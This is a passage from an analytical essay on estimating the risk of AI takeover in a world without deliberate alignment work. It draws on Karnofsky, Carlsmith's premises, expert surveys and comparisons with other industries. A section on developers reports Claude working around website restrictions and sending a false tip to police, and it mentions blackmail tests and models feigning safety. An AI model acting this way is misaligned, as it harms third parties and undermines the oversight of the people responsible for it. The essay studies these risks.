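Karnofsky argues less optimistically for a similar conclusion. In *Success without dignity* (2023), he assumes that the community working on AI takeover risk barely grows and makes no surprising discoveries, and he still sees a "nontrivial" chance (more than 10%) of avoiding takeover. His argument is therefore compatible with a risk of almost 90%. He is addressing people who think disaster is nearly certain without a breakthrough.

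Karnofsky divides the problem into two parts, the first of which is building safe AI of roughly human ability. He thinks ordinary training is likely to be dangerous, but that developers might get lucky if people can score models accurately, if models easily learn what their supervisors mean, and if training rewards each step instead of only the final result. Companies might then add fairly simple precautions, such as AI "watchdogs" trained to make the best case that another AI is dangerous.

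The world then has to prevent more dangerous systems from taking over. Safe AI systems could help by doing alignment research, demonstrating the danger in a way governments can't ignore, or fixing security holes faster than attackers find them. Any of these might keep misaligned systems rare and outnumbered. Karnofsky doesn't expect any safeguard to be satisfactory, but he points out that flawed safeguards can still work, just as a bed net full of holes can still prevent malaria.

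He considers three objections: AI might pass human ability too quickly for this to work, human-level AI might have ambitious aims of its own, and a few misaligned systems might defeat many aligned ones. He gives each a less than 50% chance of being right, but the combined risk could still be high. If each independently had a 40% chance of being right, and any one would defeat the plan, the chance of the plan being defeated by at least one of them would be 1 − 0.6³, or 78%.

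One part of the argument has weakened since 2023. Karnofsky was encouraged that the best models of the time had a lot of pretraining and very little reinforcement learning, though he guessed that this would get worse. Companies now rely much more on reinforcement learning, often with automatic checks that reward only the result.

Karnofsky's scenario also keeps the safety field at its 2023 level, with several hundred people already at work, whereas the baseline excludes their work entirely. Someone could accept his argument and still believe that avoiding catastrophe depends on that work.

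### What developers and governments have done

Recent incidents at Anthropic show how one company responded to visible failures. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and ordinary internal use. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on some sites. In July it sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

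This is roughly what Shah predicted. The failures were small, the company noticed them, and it accepted a drawback to prevent more. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the false tip, which the police called unacceptable. And removing internet access protects websites but doesn't change the model's willingness to get around restrictions. It allows time for a proper repair but could also make one seem less urgent.

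Companies have been less reliable about their promises. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable, firmly committed it to many specific actions. Later versions weakened some of that language, and the third mostly dropped the word "commitment". Shah thinks the change was sensible, because research moves quickly and a promise can come to require the wrong thing. Two or three years before he said this, for example, people favoured adding alignment research to a model's training text, and many now want to filter it out. He also thinks companies will always find a way out of a promise they no longer want to keep, and he would rather have outside auditors check what they do. Voluntary promises about what a company will do years from now are therefore weak evidence for estimating the baseline.

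The US government has so far relied mostly on voluntary measures. In September 2026, six large technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on "super intelligence" that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).

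Some states have gone further. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's law is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws make failures harder to hide, but mostly leave companies to decide which precautions are good enough.

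### Why this record is hard to use

People worried about existential risk brought about much of this response. Anthropic's founders started the company partly because of such worries, and it might not have investigated its own models so closely without them. Amodei's call for a slower pace came from the same concern. California's law deals with catastrophic risks that few legislators would have thought of without years of warnings from researchers. A world with only ordinary safety work would lack much of this, so predictions based on the actual record will overestimate how much safety companies and governments would supply in that world.

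Removing these people's influence would also change how fast AI develops. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who worried about advanced AI, and their companies helped create the competition that now makes caution harder. A strict baseline includes the companies but not their alignment work. If the people who worried about AI had never existed, it might have arrived later, and perhaps from less careful developers.

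An estimator can still ask, for each response, who would have pushed for it without any fear of takeover. The Philadelphia police would have objected anyway, because a false tip had wasted their time and the company was slow to tell them. The White House accord is less clear. An administration keen to press ahead agreed to it with companies including Nvidia and Meta, but only after the call for a slower pace had made safety a public issue. Few ordinary customers would have asked Anthropic to test whether Claude would blackmail an engineer.

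Google DeepMind used to ask its researchers what had changed their minds about AI safety. Shah recalls that all but about one named an improvement in AI capabilities, such as the release of GPT-4. This is mildly encouraging for the baseline, because capabilities would also improve in a world without deliberate alignment work. But these researchers worked alongside a safety team and already knew the arguments about AI safety. People who had never heard those arguments might have been impressed by GPT-4 but not worried about it.

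### How other industries responded to danger

Older industries offer evidence that worries about AI could not have influenced. The American nuclear industry is one of the better examples. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants took less than a year to set up a body to inspect one another's plants. They had little to gain by cutting corners because they competed little with one another, and they had a strong shared interest in safety because they knew that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Shah expects AI developers to have similar incentives.

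Airlines and aircraft makers have made flying very safe, partly because crashes are public, investigators can usually find the cause, and passengers can choose to stay away. Even so, they haven't always fixed a problem in time to prevent another crash. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Boeing started work on a software fix while the model kept flying, and a second one crashed in Ethiopia the following March, killing 157. Regulators didn't ground the model worldwide until after the second crash.

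Leaded petrol is a clearer case of a surface fix. Five workers at a refinery in New Jersey died of lead poisoning in 1924. Manufacturers made their factories safer and went back to selling the fuel, which spread lead through the air for decades. The United States didn't ban it for road vehicles until 1996. The workers' deaths were sudden and easy to trace to the factory, but the harm to the public was slow, spread across millions of people and hard for any one of them to notice.

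These cases suggest that ordinary incentives would work well against AI agents that delete files or send false tips to the police, because someone quickly notices the harm and knows whom to blame. They would work much less well against a model that behaves perfectly wherever customers can see it. All three industries could also learn from fatal accidents because enough people survived to make changes, but a successful AI takeover might leave no one able to do that.

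## Estimates people have given, and how to compare them

Nearly all published estimates of AI risk are expected risks, not baselines. Aird's (2020) public database lists 13 estimates of existential risk from AI, and only one, by Rohin Shah, describes a world where longtermists do nothing more. A later survey also included a question about such a world. Anyone who wants a baseline has to start from these few figures or work backwards from an expected risk.

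### Interviews with optimists

In 2019 AI Impacts asked Shah how likely things were to go well without additional safety research. Shah first answered 80–90%, then settled on 90% but worried that this was overconfident. The remaining 10% covers only AI that works against people in pursuit of its own goals, not misuse or gradual disempowerment. It also reflects Shah's own reasoning, before any adjustment for other researchers' views.

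The 10% depends heavily on gradual progress. Shah put the chance of disaster at about 70% if AI jumped within a week from below human level to far above it, though with much less confidence. If d is the chance of such a jump and r is the risk without one, then

0.7d + r(1 − d) = 0.1.

If the overall risk is 10% and the risk given a jump is 70%, the chance of a jump can't be more than about 14%, even if there is no risk without one. If the risk without a jump is 5%, the chance of a jump is about 8%. Someone who accepts the 70% and the 5% but thinks a jump is 40% likely should put the overall risk at 31%.

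Shah later gave sudden jumps more weight. By Aird's reading of Shah's comments, this raised the risk estimate without longtermists' work from about 10% to about 15% in 2020, and the estimate with their work from about 5% to about 9%. Shah got the 5% by supposing that longtermists could halve the risk, so the two estimates aren't independent evidence of how much their work achieves.

In 2019, Paul Christiano estimated a 10% loss of the future's expected value, which a concerted effort could reduce to 5%. According to Rohin Shah's summary, he started by reasoning that few things can each destroy 10% of the future's value, because otherwise little would be left. Any particular danger is therefore unlikely, at the outset, to be that bad. He then considered the arguments for disaster and several ways they could fail. There might be no problem, a little effort might solve it, or people might agree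 not to build dangerous systems. Any one of these would be enough to avoid disaster.

Readers of the summary objected to the starting point, because such losses multiply rather than add. Ten independent dangers that each removed 10% of the future's value would still leave 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of it. Christiano's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that dozens of dangers are this serious, but only a weak reason to doubt that AI is one of them. He also called the 10% "kind of a random number" and said he would give different figures if asked again. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation.

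The other two interviewees were the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Adam Gleave. Hanson expected advanced AI to take centuries, which is hard to reconcile with progress since then. Gleave gave about a 10% chance that AI safety is as hard as a caricature of MIRI's view suggests. Aird also records that Gleave gave a 20–30% chance that developers will solve the problem by default unless they are completely careless. AI Impacts was looking for people who thought AI might be safe by default, so the fact that all four were fairly optimistic is weak evidence of what researchers in general believed.

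### A survey about missing effort

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, describe a survey of AI safety and governance researchers that they ran in August 2020. They wrote to 135 people and received 75 responses. One question asked for the risk in a world where AI safety and governance receive no further work or money from people aligned with three sets of ideas: longtermism, effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources) and "rationality" (a related community interested in better reasoning). The answers were much higher than for the actual world:

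| Existential catastrophe due to AI | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| At any time | 23% | 10% |
| Within 50 years | 12% | 5% |
| At any time, with no further work by those three groups | 32% | 25% |

Respondents had to keep everything else about the world the same, including how important or solvable AI risk seems, so the question was about removing the effort, as calculating B − W requires. But the imagined world still includes all safety work from before August 2020, and companies and governments can still respond to danger, so the baseline B should be higher than these respondents' answers.

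The medians of 10% and 25% differ by 15 percentage points, but the typical respondent may have credited these groups with a larger or smaller reduction in risk. Suppose three people put the risk at 5%, 10% and 60% with the effort, and at 10%, 25% and 65% without it. The median rises by 15 points, although two of the three people think the effort lowers the risk by only 5. The difference between means, however, equals the average of the individual differences. If the same people answered both questions, they thought on average that the groups' future work would lower the risk by 9 points.

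Many respondents worked at organisations with close ties to these groups, such as MIRI and the funder Open Philanthropy, so they were partly judging how much people like themselves were needed, and may have overestimated it. They also knew more than most people about what the groups were doing, and no comparable survey of outsiders exists.

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. The first question in *Existential risk from AI survey results* sounds similar but measures something else. It asked how likely the future is to be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. Bensinger's notes said the comparison was with a huge effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working together for 200 years before advanced AI arrives. The mean answer was about 30% and the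 median was 20%.

The answers therefore estimate how much additional research could reduce the risk, starting from the actual world. Someone might think the risk is 80% with no deliberate alignment work, 15% in the actual world and 5% after the huge effort. That person would answer about 10%, and readers couldn't infer the 80% from that answer.

Bensinger's second question was about catastrophe caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The mean answer was about 40% and the median was 30%. These are estimates of the expected risk from misalignment. Some people answered the two questions very differently. One gave 20% for the first and 90% for the second, explaining that avoiding disaster would take a major effort on many things besides technical research.

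### Estimates of the actual risk

Larger and more recent groups have given only expected risks. Their medians vary by a factor of more than 60:

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields | Extinction or permanent disempowerment of humanity before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |
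| 2,778 AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment because of AI, in three versions of the question | 5% or 10% | 14–19% |
| AI experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament | Extinction because of AI by 2100 | 3% | – |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | Extinction because of AI by 2100 | 0.38% | – |

The summit's organisers collected their figures in February 2026. Half of the 59 respondents answered between 14% and 50%, and nine answered 70% or more. The question didn't mention AI, so the answers also include engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Several people added that permanent disempowerment need not be an existential catastrophe. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought disempowerment much more likely, but wasn't sure disempowerment would make the future bad.

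The researchers in the 2023 survey had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, and most did not work on safety. The medians come from AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey. The means come from *Polls and surveys*, a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. The means are higher because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. PauseAI quotes only the means for this survey, which makes researchers look more worried than the typical respondent was.

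Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. In the tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, they spent months exchanging arguments with experts, and the two groups still disagreed. Individual answers varied even more, with the middle 90% ranging from about one in a million to 37% after excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. In a later project, the institute had a smaller group of worried experts and sceptics, the latter mostly superforecasters, examine one another's reasons. The worried experts finished with a median of 20% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%. The gap is therefore unlikely to exist only because each side hasn't heard the other's arguments.

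The tournament's superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, for example on how soon AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is a good reason to distrust a low risk estimate that depends on advanced AI arriving late, but it matters less for one that depends on people staying in control of such AI. If a superforecaster gave an estimate of 0.38% while assuming a 50% chance that advanced AI would arrive by 2100, raising that chance to 100% would only double the estimate to 0.76%.

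Another approach is to use a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to AI that their outcomes suggest how often things go wrong. The economist Zachary Freitas-Groff reached figures from 5% to 60% this way. The range is wide because it's unclear which cases resemble AI. New technologies that people feared have rarely destroyed the societies that built them, but many species have died out after a more capable competitor arrived. Societies usually tried to control the technologies they feared, so estimates based on those technologies are also expected risks rather than baselines. The species did nothing like alignment work, so estimates based on them are closer to a baseline in that respect, but the comparison is limited because they didn't build their competitors, as people are building AI.

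### How the choice of respondents affects the result

The summit survey shows how a group's average can reflect the invitation list. A critic pointed out that the organisers invited people partly for sharing certain views, gave them essays by prominent people who held those views, then polled them and presented the results as the opinion of the field's leaders. The organisers accepted that the meeting selected for people worried about existential risk, but replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading much of the material. The objection about who was invited is hard to answer, because people who think the danger is small rarely become leaders in AI safety.

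A few people with extreme views can have a large effect in a small survey. Five of Bensinger's 44 respondents said they worked at MIRI, and their mean answer to the second question was 80%. Leaving them out lowers the overall mean from about 40% to about 35%. Among people who named another employer, the mean was about 28%. The MIRI respondents therefore explain only part of the difference from the survey by Clarke and colleagues.

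Another problem with surveys of AI researchers is that most of the people contacted don't reply. About 15% replied to the 2023 survey, and those who find the subject silly may have been less likely to do so. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the survey and discusses it alongside effective altruism's growing focus on AI, which critics say distracts from present harms such as discrimination. That complaint is about priorities and doesn't show that the answers were unrepresentative. AI Impacts answers a more specific complaint, that only a handful of people answered the questions about extinction. There were two types of question, and 97% of respondents answered some version of one type and 95% some version of the other.

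AI experts don't necessarily know the arguments about takeover. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such concepts. Learning the arguments may make people worry, in which case answers from people who don't know them deserve less weight. But people who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject, and a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

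Asking more people doesn't help much if they all learned from the same sources. Aird warns that many estimators had probably seen one another's figures and talked at length. When the errors of any two respondents have correlation ρ, the average of n answers is only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 75 respondents and an invented correlation of 0.3, that is about three. An average of 75 opinions can look precise while being wrong by a wide margin.

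People may also give different numbers in public. One commenter on Bensinger's survey recalled feeling uneasy about answering 65% in an earlier anonymous survey, for fear of making the community look strange. Another pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys produced lower figures than Bensinger's, so embarrassment can't explain the whole pattern.

### How the question affects the answer

Even experts can give inconsistent answers when the wording changes. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts randomly gave each researcher one of three versions of a question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. One group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause it at any time, and another estimated the chance within a hundred years. Both groups had a median of 5%. The third group considered only cases where humans were unable to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%,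 even though a narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Mentioning loss of control probably brought a vivid scenario to mind. Since wording can make this much difference, we shouldn't read much into a gap of 5 percentage points between surveys.

The answer options may also affect people's estimates. Clarke and colleagues offered fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, whereas Bensinger let people write any number. Bensinger suggested that offering so many low options could make low answers seem normal, though he doubted that listing them first made much difference. He also acknowledged a bias in the other direction, since his respondents knew who was asking and that he considered the risk high. Nobody randomly assigned people to the two formats, so the size of either effect is unknown.

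The phrase "drastically less than it could have been" in Bensinger's questions caused more confusion. Bensinger would count a permanent loss of 10% of the reachable galaxies as an existential catastrophe, while Ord reserves the term for cases where most of humanity's potential is gone. Other respondents wondered whether a wonderful future that could have been far better still would count. Someone who expects many lasting but moderate mistakes with AI could answer 60% under Bensinger's definition and 10% under Ord's.

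Christiano's later estimates differ considerably by event. In April 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, according to *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*. Of this, 15 percentage points came from systems that humans build, and the rest from later systems built by AI. At the same time he gave a 46% chance that humanity would somehow have irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI. His 10% from 2019 was a share of expected value, and a takeover need not destroy all of the future's value, so the 22% does not show that he had become twice as worried.

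Lists of people's estimates usually hide these differences. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) gives figures from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to over 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, and includes 50% for Holden Karnofsky "on a somewhat related question". Such a list is good evidence that informed people disagree, but it is not a set of measurements to average.

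Scope also matters within a single survey. Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened and divide the probability among several causes. The median respondent gave 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI gains control or pursues the wrong goals. The rest went to war, misuse and other causes. Respondents' median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, so the 50% is a rough guide. It still suggests that alignment work could affect only about half of the risk these researchers had in mind.

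### Turning an expected risk into a baseline

To convert an expected risk into a baseline, an estimator needs to know what the respondent was imagining. If possible, they should ask:

1. What event does the figure cover, and by what date?
2. How much of it comes from takeover by misaligned AI?
3. What deliberate alignment work does the respondent expect people to do?
4. If that work disappeared and the problem stayed just as hard, how much higher would the takeover risk be?

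The last two answers give f, the fraction of the takeover risk that the expected work removes. If W is the expected risk of takeover and B is the risk without the work, then W = B(1 − f), so

B = W / (1 − f).

A summit attendee who gave the median answer, 25%, might explain it as follows (the details are invented). She attributes 3 percentage points to dangers unrelated to AI, 8 to misuse, seizure of power and gradual disempowerment, and 14 to takeover by misaligned AI. She expects advanced AI well before 2100, so the time limit makes little difference. She expects deliberate alignment work to remove 40% of the takeover risk, so her baseline for takeover is 14% / 0.6, or about 23%. If alignment work doesn't affect the other AI risks, and two catastrophes rarely happen together, her baseline for AI as a whole is about 31%.

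When nobody can ask the respondent, published pairs of estimates offer a rough guide to f:

| Estimate | Without the effort | With the effort | Fraction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah, 2019–2020 | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Shah, revised in 2020 | 15% | 9% | 40% |
| Christiano, 2019 (loss of expected value) | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Clarke and colleagues, means | 32% | 23% | 28% |
| Clarke and colleagues, medians | 25% | 10% | 60% |

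Ord's estimates for all existential risks together also imply a reduction of about half. Using 28% and 60% for the attendee gives a takeover baseline between 19% and 35%. The higher end is more plausible for a strict baseline, which excludes all deliberate alignment work, because most of these pairs exclude only work by longtermists or similar groups. Christiano's pair is less comparable, since his 10% isn't a baseline.

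The formula can also be used to find inconsistent answers. If the attendee, whose expected takeover risk is 14%, said that alignment work would remove 90% of the risk, her baseline would be 140%, which is impossible. She can credit the work with removing at most 86%.

To estimate a group's baseline, it's better to convert each person's answer and then average the results than to convert the average answer. If one person expects a 5% risk of takeover and thinks alignment work removes 80% of the danger, and another expects 45% and thinks it removes 10%, their baselines are 25% and 50%, which average 37.5%. Converting their average expected risk (25%) using the average fraction of danger removed (45%) gives about 45% instead. This mistake is likely because some of the people who give the highest estimates, such as MIRI's leaders, also expect the least from alignment research.

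Different assumptions about alignment effort can't explain why superforecasters and worried experts disagree so much. If a superforecaster's 0.38% were entirely takeover risk and alignment work removed 60% of the danger, the baseline would still be below 1%. For the baseline to reach 38%, the superforecaster would have to think that alignment work removes 99% of the danger. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about how dangerous AI is without that work, or how soon it will arrive.

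## Combining the parts into a baseline estimate

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe. One approach is to split the path to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. Carlsmith (2021) does this with six premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* His result is an expected risk, because his estimates already account for the safety work he expected. To get a baseline, an estimator has to find which estimates assume that work and remove its effect.

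### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that can outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems can also make plans and carry them out, and they understand what they could gain from having power over people.

| Premise (each assumes the ones above it) | Carlsmith's value | What it mainly depends on |
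|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | Technology |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Technology and markets |
| 3. Building systems that won't seek power is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | Technology and safety effort |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Safety effort |
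| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Safety effort, and how capable the systems are |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | What the AI would do with the future, and what is worth valuing |

Multiplying the six values gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the total to more than 10%, without new values for the premises.

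The third premise is the hardest to classify. Carlsmith thinks that training against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary tests would reveal many problems before release. But a system might pretend to be safer than it is, or a company might knowingly release a risky system to keep up with its rivals. The difficulty of controlling what a neural network aims at is partly a fact about the technology, but how much researchers will have learned about it by the time advanced AI arrives depends on effort.

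Effort matters more directly in the next two premises. The trillion-dollar damage threshold is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so Carlsmith expects smaller failures to come first and gives people some chance of responding well to them. If people don't respond well, he still gives them a 60% chance of stopping the damage from growing into a complete loss of control.

### A worked example

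The changes in this example are illustrative. Suppose that companies have already built advanced AI and put it to use. The first two premises are then true, and the other four give an expected risk of

W = 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 9.9%.

Now remove deliberate alignment work. With nobody looking for signs of a takeover, companies are more likely to keep dangerous systems in use, so the fourth premise rises from 65% to 80%. People also have fewer tools for regaining control, so the fifth rises from 40% to 55%. Neither goes to 100%, because companies would still try to avoid trillion-dollar losses and governments would still resist an AI that openly seized power. The baseline is then

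B = 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.55 × 0.95 ≈ 16.7%.

Under these inputs, all deliberate alignment work combined lowers the risk by 6.8 percentage points, or about 41% of the baseline risk. That share is within the 28–60% range implied by published pairs of estimates.

The result depends heavily on the size of the two increases. If removing the work raised the fourth and fifth premises only to 70% and 45%, the baseline would be 12.0% and the work would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points. If it raised them to 90% and 75%, the baseline would be 25.7% and the work would lower the risk by about 16 points. The evidence from experiments and companies' behaviour supports an increase but doesn't establish its size.

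### Where sceptics and pessimists differ

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters about the same premises. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives their median answers as 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. Nate Soares of MIRI is at the other extreme. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gave 95% for a premise like the third and 95% for everything after it.

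| | Superforecasters | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 3 | 58% | 40% | 95% |
| Premises 4–6 together | 0.5% | 25% | 95% |
| Risk once advanced AI is in use | 0.3% | 9.9% | 90% |
| Risk with effort removed from premises 4 and 5 | 0.9% | 16.7% | 90–95% |

For the superforecasters, the last row doubles the odds of the fourth and fifth premises, roughly as the worked example did with Carlsmith's. Soares gave one figure for the last three premises together, so for him the row shows a range, from leaving that figure unchanged to raising it to certainty.

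The superforecasters thought alignment would be harder than Carlsmith did, yet their estimate of the risk is more than thirty times lower because of what they expect to happen after companies release misaligned systems. The fifth premise matters most. When their values are put into Carlsmith's calculation one at a time, their value for the fifth premise lowers his 9.9% estimate to 1.2%, while their values for the fourth and sixth each lower it only to about 4%. Their value for the third raises it to 14%.

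So a sceptic and a pessimist could agree that alignment is hard and still give very different estimates of the risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project with worried experts and sceptics, the questions most likely to change the worried group's minds tended to concern alignment, while those most likely to change the sceptics' minds tended to concern lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). An experiment that settled one group's main question might therefore barely change the other group's estimate.

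The philosopher David Thorstad, who reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave very low probabilities, doubts the reasoning behind the fourth premise. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of its leading defences establishes one. This is a good reason not to treat power-seeking as certain, but it isn't enough to justify a probability near zero, since a claim can be likely without being established.

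How much alignment work reduces risk also depends on which of the table's estimates is used. Removing the work from these two premises adds about 0.6 percentage points to the superforecasters' risk, 6.8 to Carlsmith's and less than 5 to Soares's. The superforecasters think disaster is very unlikely, so the work has little risk to remove, while Soares thinks it is nearly certain because he expects the work to fail.

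### Objections to multiplying many steps

Critics object that enough steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Six steps at 80% each multiply to only 26%. People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities, so each extra step tends to pull the total down. A comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives an extreme case where ten needless steps at 99% each lower an estimate to about 90% of its original value.

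Rob Bensinger of MIRI made a related complaint in the discussion of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. Carlsmith's 5% estimate implies 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070, which Bensinger thought was far too high. Carlsmith replied that estimating the conclusion directly can hide how many things have to go wrong. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only weak evidence that the number of premises doesn't matter, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. But Soares also used the three-premise version and got 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 77%, so the number of premises can't explain most of his disagreement with Carlsmith.

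The superforecasters' answers give the objection some support. Their median estimates for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but when they directly estimated the chance that all six were true, they said 1%. Going step by step may have made them too optimistic. The gap could also come from multiplying medians, because the median for each step can come from a different person. Suppose one person gives two steps probabilities of 90% and 20%, a second gives 20% and 90%, and a third gives 10% and 10%. The median for each step is 20%, so the medians multiply to 4%, although the first two people's estimates each multiply to 18%.

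The estimate also depends on whether the argument lists conditions for catastrophe or for survival. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's approach, in which catastrophe requires several conditions to hold together, with one Soares uses elsewhere, in which any of several conditions can cause it. If survival requires six things to go right and each has an 80% chance, the risk is 74%, compared with 26% if catastrophe requires six conditions with the same chances. With a list of survival conditions, the same reluctance to give extreme probabilities makes the risk look too high. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which turns Carlsmith's premises into an interactive model, points out that requiring a fixed list of successes rules out muddling through without some of them. People who discussed the model thought Carlsmith's version leaned towards optimism but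 advised against simply switching to the pessimistic one. An estimator can try both and investigate if the answers are very different.

Another objection is that the premises are correlated. The multiplication rule doesn't require them to be independent, but each probability must assume that the earlier premises are true. This is easy to get wrong. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it's easy, the third premise has a 10% chance and the fourth a 40% chance. If it's hard, the chances are 70% and 90%. The averages are 40% and 65%, the same as Carlsmith's values, and they multiply to 26%. But the chance that both are true is

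0.5 × (0.10 × 0.40) + 0.5 × (0.70 × 0.90) = 33.5%.

If the third premise is true, alignment is more likely to be hard, which raises the probability of the fourth premise from 65% to 84%. Keeping it at 65% would give a risk of 9.9% instead of 12.7%.

Catastrophe could also happen in ways the six premises leave out. A company might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts that the product of his six probabilities is a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two. Superforecasters put the chance of any existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. This is about twenty times what their estimates for the last four premises imply, though the longer period explains an unknown part of the difference.

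Leaving out a route sets its probability to zero, so an estimate should include every route that matters. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an AI takeover can end in doom because the AI is misaligned, or because it is well aligned but people can't correct it. If the first has a 40% chance, and the second has a 20% chance when the first doesn't happen, the total is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.20, or 52%. Adding 40% and 20% would give too high a total, because the 20% applies only to the cases where the first doesn't happen.

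### Why a range is better than a single number

Carlsmith called his estimate unstable. His central figure moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. The worked example is no more certain. Its baseline could be from 4% to 38% if the third premise ranges from 20% to 60%, the fourth from 65% to 90% and the fifth from 35% to 75%.

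A range can mislead if the estimator summarises it badly. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, replaced Carlsmith's single values with ranges and got a headline risk of about 1.6%. That figure is a geometric mean of many simulated forecasts, which gives very low forecasts a lot of weight. To see why the choice of average matters, suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but their mean is 25%, the same as for two steps at 50% each.

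The mean is the right figure for someone deciding how seriously to take the risk, because it is their overall probability of catastrophe. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* widened the uncertainty around Carlsmith's values, which lowered the median from 5% to about 0.75% but hardly changed the mean, so the overall risk estimate stayed about the same.

The spread is still useful. According to a comment on the forum version of Bates's essay, *Dissolving AI Risk*, the essay implies a 33.2% chance that we live in a world where the risk is below 1%, and a 7.6% chance that we live in one where it is above 35%. Research that revealed which kind of world we live in would be valuable even if it didn't lower the risk in either.

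An average can also hide where effort matters. Consider two invented people who both put the baseline at about 17%:

- Ana thinks alignment has a 60% chance of being easy, with a baseline risk of 2%, and a 40% chance of being hard, with a baseline risk of 39%. She expects effort to lower these risks to 1% and 23%.
- Ben thinks alignment has a 90% chance of being fairly easy, with a baseline risk of 8%, and a 10% chance of being so hard that the risk is 95% whatever anyone does.

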